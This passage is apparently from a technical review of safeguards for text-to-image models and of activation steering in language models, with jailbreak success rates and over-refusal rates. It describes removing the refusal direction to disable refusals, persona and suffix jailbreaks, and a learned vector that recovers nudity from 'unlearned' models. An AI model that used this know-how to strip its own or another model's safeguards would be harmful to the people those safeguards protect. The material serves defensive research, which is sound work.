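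SP-Guard adapts the strength of the correction to the prompt. During the first ten steps, it measures how closely the direction of the user's prompt matches the direction of each unsafe concept. It averages the matches for each concept and uses the highest average as a risk score. It then multiplies the correction by this score and applies it only to the tenth of the latent that the unsafe description affects most. On Ring-A-Bell, 25% of images were unsafe. On the three other prompt sets, SP-Guard's rate of unsafe images was 1 to 7 percentage points higher than Max's, so its main advantage was image quality, with an FID of 20.8.

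*SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small add-on network to make this adjustment. The network is meant to leave guidance unchanged for harmless prompts and reverse it for harmful ones. Training it requires labelled examples of both, which the other methods here don't need.

Very strong guidance can also distort safety measurements. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the usual classifiers often label an image as safe when it has collapsed into meaningless noise. A method can therefore get a low attack success rate by ruining the image. They instead had a vision-language model sort images into four groups, including one for images that no longer matched the request. Their own method steers each affected region away from an unsafe concept, such as "naked body", and towards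 a safe alternative, such as "clothed person".

### Measuring the concept at each step

Choi and colleagues' method, Concept Removal Guidance, keeps checking throughout generation whether the unwanted concept is appearing. It uses the same three predictions as Safe Latent Diffusion and needs no separate classifier. At each step it computes a score based on

‖ε(p) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(p) − ε(S)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and the second is the squared distance between the prompted and unsafe predictions. The score is high when the prompt has moved the prediction far from the unprompted one and close to the unsafe one. The full version also adds up evidence from earlier steps and uses the model's current estimate of the finished image.

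If the score is below a threshold, the software doesn't change the prediction. Otherwise it calculates the smallest change that would bring the score down to the threshold, then applies that change multiplied by a factor greater than 1 for extra safety.

Suppose each prediction had only two numbers, with ε(∅) = (0, 0) and ε(S) = (1, 0). A prompt with ε(p) = (0.8, 0.6) has a squared distance of 1.0 from ε(∅) and 0.4 from ε(S), so it scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0, the smallest sufficient change moves the prediction to (0.5, 0.6). The second number doesn't change because it is unrelated to the unsafe concept. A harmless prompt with ε(p) = (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.8, which is below the threshold, so it gets no correction.

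The next table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four collections of adversarial prompts. Dynamic Negative Guidance is an earlier method that sets the guidance strength according to the estimated probability that the unwanted concept is present. FID here measures how much the defence changes images generated from harmless captions, compared with the unprotected model's images.

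| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 85% | 66% | 95% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 79% | 79% | 51% | 89% | 62.6 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 21% | 34% | 18% | 45% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1% | 3% | 6% | 16% | 36.1 |

Concept Removal Guidance stopped the most attacks on three of the four collections and changed harmless images the least. CLIP scores fell only from 31.1 to 30.9. The method also worked on two newer models, cutting P4D's success rate from 75% to 6% on SDXL and from 68% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, however, it changed harmless images about as much as a fixed negative prompt did. Violence was harder to remove. Attacks that had succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on version 1.4 still succeeded 25% to 30% of the time.

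In this table, a fixed negative prompt does far better than Safe Latent Diffusion. Yu and Moon found the opposite on Ring-A-Bell, where 73% of images were unsafe with a negative prompt and 34% with Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting. The wording of the negative prompts may explain part of the difference. Choi and colleagues' prompt listed only terms for nudity, while Yu and Moon were trying to remove several kinds of harm at once.

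None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, since all four collections existed before it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive or subtle prompts may still get through. The method also depends on an operator describing the unwanted concept well.

### Choosing the kind of correction

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents a controller that runs on top of an existing safeguard. Concept Removal Guidance varies the amount of a single correction. This controller also varies the kind of correction, choosing one of three options at each step:

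- suppress the unsafe content directly
- apply a restrained correction that protects the harmless parts of the prompt
- add nothing and let the original safeguard continue

The controller rules out any correction that would conflict too much with the harmless content, then picks the remaining correction best supported by the evidence of unsafe content. The researchers added it to Safe Latent Diffusion and to SAFREE, which edits the model's representation of the prompt to remove unsafe meaning. They tested both combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with adversarial prompts for nudity.

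| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81% | 96% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48% | 63% | 88% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| The same with the controller | 9% | 6% | 17% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 35% | 60% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| The same with the controller | 2.5% | 14% | 17% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

The controller made the images from both safeguards much safer and improved FID, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well. Its effect was smaller on CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm, where it lowered the share of inappropriate images from 17% to 13% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 15% to 9% with SAFREE.

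These results do not show whether the controller is better than Concept Removal Guidance, because neither paper tested the other's method. About 16% or 17% of MMA-Diffusion attacks still succeed against either method. Ring-A-Bell attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 93% of the time in one paper and 80% in the other, so the test conditions must have differed. The FID figures are not comparable either, because they use different reference images.

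Methods like these make every image take longer to generate, as *TEA* (2026) points out, but the controller added only 0.16 seconds to the 4.9 seconds that SAFREE took per image on an H100, a data-centre chip.

### Generators that take only a few steps

Some newer generators need only a few steps because their developers trained them to imitate a slower model. According to *VSF* (2025), these generators usually run without classifier-free guidance, and forcing it on makes their output unusable. A negative prompt can then produce an unnatural blend of the wanted and unwanted images instead of removing the unwanted content.

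*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) attributes the weakness to large differences between the two predictions, as in the few-step model FLUX-schnell. Recent methods therefore apply the contrast inside the network's attention layers, which combine information from the prompt and the image. The strong results above come from samplers that took about 50 steps, so they may not hold for few-step models.

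### When the model has already unlearned the concept

Developers can also fine-tune a generator to "unlearn" an unsafe concept. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding guidance to such a generator offers further protection. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had unlearned unsafe content to different degrees, and counted how many of 95 adversarial prompts for nudity produced a safe image.

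| Degree of unlearning | Unlearning only | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With a learned unsafe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Heavy | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| Light | 72% | 72% | 99% |
| Lightest | 44% | 48% | 94% |

Ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting raised the share of safe images by at most five percentage points. SAFREE made two of the four versions less safe, and in the worse case the share of safe images fell from 93% to 84%. The results for violence were more mixed than the paper's title implies. Both methods slightly reduced safety on the most heavily unlearned version, but they raised the share of safe images from 19% to about 58% on the most lightly unlearned one.

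Shin and colleagues' explanation is that the unlearned model no longer responds to explicit words such as "nudity". In the formula for Safe Latent Diffusion, ε(S) would then be almost the same as ε(∅), so the correction, which is a multiple of their difference, would be close to zero. The model can still produce nudity in response to other inputs that the negative prompt does not describe.

Their remedy replaces the written description with a vector learned from a small set of unsafe images, so that it represents the concept as the unlearned model still encodes it. This vector resembles the optimised "soft" prompts used in contrastive decoding. The last column of the table shows Safe Latent Diffusion with such a vector. Learning one takes about 15 minutes per model but requires a collection of harmful images. The learned vector also changes the pictures more than ordinary guidance does. On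 the lightly unlearned version, similarity to the original model's images (where 1 means identical) was 0.77 with unlearning only, 0.74 with ordinary guidance and 0.63 with the learned vector.

A vector learned on one unlearned version of Stable Diffusion also worked as a negative prompt on the other three. When used as an ordinary prompt, it made the original model produce a harmful image. This suggests that unlearning had mostly removed the link between the words and the concept but left the concept in the model. Unlearning in language models has the same problem.

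## How is a steering vector made, and does it do what its label says?

A steering vector gets its name, such as "refusal" or "honesty", from the examples used to make it. Only testing can show whether adding the vector changes the behaviour it is named for and nothing else.

### From paired examples to a vector

Most researchers make steering vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition, which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps for Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

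1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. For short-sightedness, both texts offer the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One text ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Braun used layer 13 and the position of the answer letter, the first place where the two texts differ.
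3. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at that layer and position.
4. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one in each pair, and average the differences.
5. Choose a steering strength α, and add αv at the same layer while the model writes its answer.

The fourth step in symbols is

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers, a is the recorded activation and n is the number of pairs. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the topic of the question. The letters A and B must swap roles at random from pair to pair, or the vector would mostly encode the difference between the two letters.

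Engineers usually find the layer by trial. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer and found that the best one hardly depended on the behaviour. It was layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. A modest number of pairs can be enough, since for most of the 36 behaviours Braun studied, a vector made from 150 pairs pointed in almost the same direction as one made from 500.

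At a strength of α = 1, steering shifts an activation by the average difference between the two sets of examples. At much higher strengths, the model's text starts to deteriorate.

### Other ways to find a direction

Contrastive Activation Addition builds on the simpler Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of texts. Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the resulting vector to make text more positive. With only one pair, every accidental difference between the two texts goes into the vector. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over hundreds of pairs, which cancels most of these differences if they vary from pair to pair.

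| Method | How the engineer finds the direction |
|---|---|
| Activation Addition | Subtract the activations for one text from those for its opposite |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Average this difference over many pairs |
| Principal component | Find the line along which the recorded activations vary most |
| Probe | Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and use its weights |
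| Sparse autoencoder feature | Train a separate network to rewrite activations as a few active components out of many, and pick the component that matches the behaviour |
| Single neuron | Use the fixed vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires |

The line of greatest variation may reflect the topic of the texts more than the behaviour. It also has no preferred end, so the engineer still needs the difference of averages to tell which way is "more". A probe finds the direction that best separates the examples, but the model may not use that direction when it generates text. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of training, and steering with its features can reduce a model's abilities. Steering with neurons needs no training or labelled examples, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that it works about as well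 as trained methods in open-weight models.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on Gemma-2-9B. The model had to work a given concept into its answers while staying fluent and following the instruction, and a judging model gave a combined score from 0 to 2. The unsteered model scored 0.17. Two principal-component methods scored 0.44 and 0.53, and the plain difference of averages scored 0.48. The paper's own method, which filters the difference of averages, scored 0.84, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03.

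### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that the first tracked the behaviour and the second tracked something unrelated. If activations average (3, 1) on examples of the wanted behaviour and (1, 1) on examples of the unwanted behaviour, the steering vector is v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

An engineer can use this vector in three ways. Let u be the vector scaled to length 1, which here is (1, 0). Let h·u be the component of activation h along u, which here is the first number of h.

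| Edit | Formula | h = (1.5, 2) becomes | h = (3, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | h + αv, with α = 1 | (3.5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Remove the component | h − (h·u)u | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Raise the component to at least 2 | h + max(0, 2 − h·u)u | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. The activation (3, 2) already matched the wanted average on its first number, and the edit raised that number to 5, well above that average. Removal sets the first number to zero, below even the unwanted examples' average of 1, so it too can produce an activation unlike any in the examples. The third edit, a form of activation capping, leaves an activation unchanged if its component is already high enough.

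The same example shows how a vector can pick up something unintended. If the second number tracks cooking and most of the wanted examples are about cooking, the wanted average might be (3, 3), which would make the vector (2, 2). Adding it would bring cooking into every answer along with the wanted behaviour.

Xenos and colleagues created this problem on purpose. They made vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from the same number of examples with about 90% drawn from one group of topics. With one method, which subtracts the average over all the concepts and does no filtering, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. They measured the contamination by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The skewed vectors reached a similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so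 they mostly encoded the topic. Deleting the topic direction from them brought the score back to 0.583.

### The refusal direction

The steering vector with the most influence on safety research comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that affected refusal in both of the ways they tested:

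- Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless instructions, including a request about yoga.
- Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on its other abilities.

Adding the direction shows that it is enough to cause a refusal, while removing it shows that refusals depend on it. If a model had another way to refuse, adding a direction could cause refusals even though removing it didn't stop them.

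Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, the kind of attack string that GCG produces, keep the refusal direction from spreading through the network. A defender can therefore try to strengthen the direction when a request looks dangerous, or weaken it to reduce over-refusal. But anyone who can edit a model's activations can also switch off its refusals, which Arditi and colleagues took as evidence that current safety training is brittle.

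*Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, summarises two later results, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another team separated a "harmfulness" direction from the refusal direction, and showed that a model's activations can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

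*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some were for safety or content policy, while others occurred because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than the rest. Steering with any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of sparse autoencoder features that the directions share, while other features shape the style of each kind of refusal. Removing a single direction left parts of the refusal mechanism in place.

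### Vectors that backfire on some inputs

Arditi and colleagues' direction worked across many models, but a direction can work well on average and still fail on individual inputs. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure such failures, in 2024. They made vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a trait such as short-sightedness or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and tested them on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat.

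For each question, the researchers varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and tracked the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the other answer. If steering works, this gap grows as α rises. In several of the 40 sets, the gap shrank for almost half of the questions, so the vector pushed the model the wrong way for those questions.

A steering vector can have a positive average effect even if it has the opposite effect on many questions. Suppose that raising α by 1 widens the gap by 2 on 55% of questions and narrows it by 1 on the other 45%. The average change is +0.65, and a developer who saw only this number would conclude that the vector works.

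The format of the answers was part of the cause. Many vectors worked better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and some favoured A or B. This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the training examples between these options.

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Traits that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The vectors also kept much of their effect when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's instructions. They transferred less well when the new prompt alone changed the model's behaviour a lot. This is a practical problem because developers often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

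Both models are now old, and multiple-choice answers are a narrow test, but the problem persists. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector for the same concept can work on one input and fail on another. Gao proposes that an activation's position around the steering axis determines whether it responds to steering.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

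Braun looked for signs of unreliable steering in Llama-2-7B-chat's recorded activations, using 36 of the same question sets. Two measures predicted reliability, and an engineer can compute both before steering.

The first is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Suppose one set of two pairs has differences of (2, 0) and (2, 0), and another set has differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both sets average to v = (2, 0), so they produce the same steering vector. Each difference in the first set has a cosine similarity of 1 with the vector, but in the second set the similarity is only 0.55, because each difference points partly away from the vector. Among the behaviours that were hardest to steer, some differences were perpendicular to the vector.

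The second measure is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

In the two-dimensional example, the "wanted" activations average 3 along the vector and the "unwanted" ones average 1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and many "unwanted" activations lie further along the vector than many "wanted" ones.

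Higher values of either measure correlated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired. The correlations are across behaviours in one small model, so a good score does not guarantee a reliable vector. Both measures are easy to compute, though, and a poor score is a reason to revise the examples or drop the method.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, for instance by adding instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction. Braun concludes that many behaviours have a more complicated shape in activation space than a straight line.

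### Reading a direction as a concept

Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. If this is right, moving further along a direction should strengthen the concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts at once.

Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In one experiment, a single vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

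Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until the steered model behaves as the researcher wants. Such vectors can exist because the layers after the edit do not respond in proportion to its size. A neuron may not respond to a small edit but fire strongly after a larger one, and many such neurons together can produce a new behaviour at each strength.

How reliable a steering vector's label is therefore depends on how the vector was tested. An engineer who tried Hewitt's first vector at one strength might reasonably call it a "negative sentiment" vector, but that label would be wrong at the other three strengths. Increasing the strength, α, may change which behaviour the vector produces as well as how much of it.

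One objection is that Hewitt designed these vectors to misbehave, whereas a difference of averages comes from real examples. He replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors often steer better while preserving the quality of the text. This is a fair defence of optimised vectors as tools, but it doesn't show that an ordinary difference of averages switches from one task to another as its strength rises. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts, but argues that nobody should assume it and that safety work should depend on strong evaluations of what an edit does.

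Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested vectors from four steering methods for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into components that include the feature for that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. A vector and a feature with the same name are therefore usually different, though either could be at fault, since the labels of the autoencoder's features are also uncertain.

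### Why beating a random direction is weak evidence

Researchers often defend a vector's label by comparing the vector with random ones of equal length. If a "truthfulness" vector raises truthfulness more than the random vectors do, they conclude that the label is correct. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined this reasoning with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers first set the strength of each direction so that it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector then had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions, which on average had 26.5% of its effect.

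This is an easy test to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The comparison therefore leaves out directions that partly resemble the real one. To include them, Luo and colleagues added 640 directions. Half were random mixtures of the eight main directions in which the activations vary, and the other half were versions of the real vector made with scrambled labels. The table groups all 960 directions by their similarity to the real vector.

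| Average cosine similarity to the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the real vector, an angle of about 73 degrees, still had almost three-quarters of its effect. A vector for a related but different concept could therefore easily have a larger effect than every random direction and be given the wrong label. The table does show that direction matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way made the model more sycophantic. But this relationship between angle and effect was measured for one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it may differ for other vectors.

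Scrambling the labels seems like a better control. The engineer swaps "wanted" and "unwanted" at random within each pair and rebuilds the vector from the same activations. When Luo and colleagues did this, four of the 320 scrambled vectors beat the real one, so the real vector failed to meet the strict statistical threshold they had set in advance.

However, many scrambled vectors still resemble the original. In the two-dimensional example, suppose every pair differs by exactly (2, 0). Swapping the labels on some pairs turns their differences into (−2, 0). Unless all the differences cancel out when averaged, the scrambled vector is either v or −v after rescaling. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and all four that beat the real one were above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses this control report these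 similarities.

Some vectors pass all of these comparisons. For example, a vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed them in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

Checking for behaviours that could be mistaken for the intended one reveals more. For example, a vector against sycophancy should make a model correct a user who is wrong, but a test of only that would give the same score to a vector that made the model disagree with everyone.

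Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user asserts the right answer. They tested one vector in Qwen3-14B and another in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and scored the models' preferences between answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the model did better when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector was making it contradict people in general. The exception was Qwen under one of the two scoring methods.

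Three people rated the models' written answers. On DeepSeek, the share with the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not fall when the user was right. On Qwen, it rose by less than 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. A developer who looked only at answer preferences would have trusted the vector for Qwen, but the written answers supported using it on DeepSeek instead.

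The same kind of gap appears between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four open-weight models. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model filled in a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the behaviour, so a vector could make a model's answers more cautious without making it take fewer risks.

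## How much harmful behaviour does activation steering prevent?

In the best-documented experiments, activation steering cut the success rate of known jailbreaks by 50% to about 85%. These experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion weights and attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

### Finding the assistant among other characters

Before developers train a language model to be an assistant, it learns to continue all kinds of text, including text in the voices of criminals and ghosts. Many jailbreaks exploit this by telling the model to play someone who would gladly help with a crime. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the ordinary assistant from these other characters. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

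1. Write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and have the model answer 240 questions under every prompt. This gives 1,200 answers per role.
2. Have a judging model discard the answers in which the model didn't take on the role.
3. Average the residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gives one vector per role.
4. Do the same for 1,200 answers that the model gives as itself.
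5. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the model's vector for itself.

The Assistant Axis is a difference of averages, like most steering vectors, but its unwanted side consists of many characters instead of one opposite behaviour.

A separate calculation supports the name "Assistant Axis". The researchers found the line along which the role vectors vary most, without using the assistant's own activations. In all three models, the consultant and reviewer roles were towards one end of this line, and the bard and ghost roles were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end. At the middle layer, the line's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71.

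Adding the axis to the activations made the models less likely to follow harmful personas. They usually gave a harmless answer that stayed on topic. For example, when prompted to play a violent eco-extremist, Llama suggested vandalism and cyber attacks without steering, but suggested boycotts when steered. Subtracting the axis made the models more likely to take on a persona's identity. Qwen, prompted to be an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

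### Drift without an attacker

A conversation can also move a model along the axis without a jailbreak attempt. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness.

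The user's latest message predicted a large part of the model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). A practical question can therefore return the model to its usual range. In one test, Qwen had answered several unethical requests while playing an insider-trading broker. After the user asked for some ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

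The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant end of the axis matters for safety by assigning the model a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The link is moderate because the axis doesn't measure harmfulness itself. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

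### Capping the activations

Constantly pushing a model towards the assistant could damage its other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore used activation capping, which sets a floor under the activation's component along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, and τ is the floor. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a component below τ rises to τ, and a higher one stays the same.

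The researchers set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the components along the axis, measured over 912,000 answers by the assistant and the other characters. This is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so many of them must fall below the floor and be pushed, though usually only slightly.

Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. They got the best results by capping activations at every token in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

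### How many attacks still succeed?

The main test used 1,100 pairs of prompts covering 44 kinds of harm. Each pair combined a system prompt that assigns a harmful persona with a question that invites a harmful answer. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the personas, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with them.

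Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic, the AI company where some of them work, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. The rates for each model in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the study, fit the lower figure.

| Model | Harmful answers without capping | With capping | Relative cut | Successful attacks out of 1,100, with capping |
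|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% | about 450 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% | about 360 |

Even a full 60% cut would leave success rates of 33% on Qwen and 26% on Llama, far above the rate for the same questions without a persona. An attacker can also try several personas. If attempts were independent, at least one of three different personas would succeed 70% of the time against the capped Llama and 79% against the capped Qwen. Capping alone is therefore a weak barrier to a determined attacker, though it may stop many casual ones.

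The researchers found no measurable overall loss of ability when they tested instruction following (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU), arithmetic (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some scores rose slightly, with Qwen going from 81% to 83% on GSM8K and Llama from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench.

To get these results, Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of depth, number of layers and floor, then picked the one with the best trade-off between harmful answers and benchmark scores. They chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks as in the reported results, so the effect would probably be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

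They also replayed a few long conversations with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's growing belief that the user was awakening an AI. With capping, it hedged its claims about consciousness. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Because the users were simulated and their messages stayed fixed, these cases show only that capping can help in such conversations, not how often it would.

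### Setting the strength for each request

Jailbreaks differ in how far they move a model's activations away from refusal. A fixed steering strength high enough to counter the largest shifts can make the model refuse harmless questions. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the strength separately for each request.

They used two directions. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average on harmful requests that it answered. The second direction is the average on harmless requests that the model answered, minus the same average on answered harmful ones, so a request further along it looks more harmless. The edit is

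h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

where vᵣ pushes towards refusal and v꜀ towards compliance. The published formula for v꜀ projects the second direction onto the refusal direction, which means that both pushes act along the same line. The second direction mainly serves to measure how harmless a request looks.

Each strength is a straight-line function of the request's position along the matching direction, with an upper and a lower limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength is

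λᵣ = −0.02 × position − 1.2, limited to between 0.08 and 0.22

Requests disguised by the AutoDAN attack had an average position of −74.8, which gives a refusal strength of 0.30, so the upper limit of 0.22 applies. The harmless questions in XSTest averaged −40.7, which gives −0.39, so the lower limit of 0.08 applies. These questions still get a slight push towards refusal, but the compliance vector offsets it. Its strength averaged 0.32 on XSTest and only 0.03 on AutoDAN.

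The method needs few examples. The researchers used 15 answered harmful requests for Llama, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, along with equal numbers of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then tuned the steering strengths on four public jailbreak prompts left out of the final test.

The table shows the share of attacks that the model failed to refuse, before and after steering. AIM, GCG and AutoDAN are described earlier. Cipher and Jailbroken encode the request, Multilingual translates it into a language with little training data, and ReNeLLM hides it in a task such as editing code.

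| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 43% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 94% → 9% |
| AutoDAN | 70% → 0% | 53% → 2% | 69% → 5% |
| Cipher | 100% → 18% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 25% |
| GCG | 40% → 10% | 12% → 8% | 10% → 14% |
| Jailbroken | 39% → 15% | 54% → 22% | 43% → 14% |
| Multilingual | 33% → 0% | 86% → 10% | 99% → 14% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% → 14% | 97% → 4% | 73% → 18% |
| Average | 55% → 8% | 59% → 8% | 70% → 14% |

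AdaSteer helped in every case except GCG against Gemma. However, the measure favours AdaSteer, because GPT-4o checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a garbled or harmless answer counted as a successful attack. Some of the 100% rates for Cipher may come from models that failed to decode the request. Harmless redirections, which Lu and colleagues counted as safe, would be failures under this measure, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

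With steering, Llama answered 98% of the harmless questions in two over-refusal tests, up from 94% without it. Gemma's rate rose from 86% to 93%, while Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. When the researchers removed the second direction, which pushes the model to comply, Llama refused just as many attacks but answered only 74% of the harmless questions.

Conditional steering did worse in the same tests. CAST applies its edit only when a request resembles known harmful ones. With CAST, Qwen failed to refuse 58% of attacks and Gemma 66%, almost as many as with no defence. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, so the request may not resemble known harmful ones closely enough to trigger the edit.

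*TERM* (2026), a newer method for editing the residual stream, reached a 97% defence rate on seven jailbreak benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and refused 1.4% of harmless requests. Removing its calibration against a baseline lowered the defence rate only to 94% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 78%. A model can reach a high defence rate by refusing nearly everything, so the defence rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

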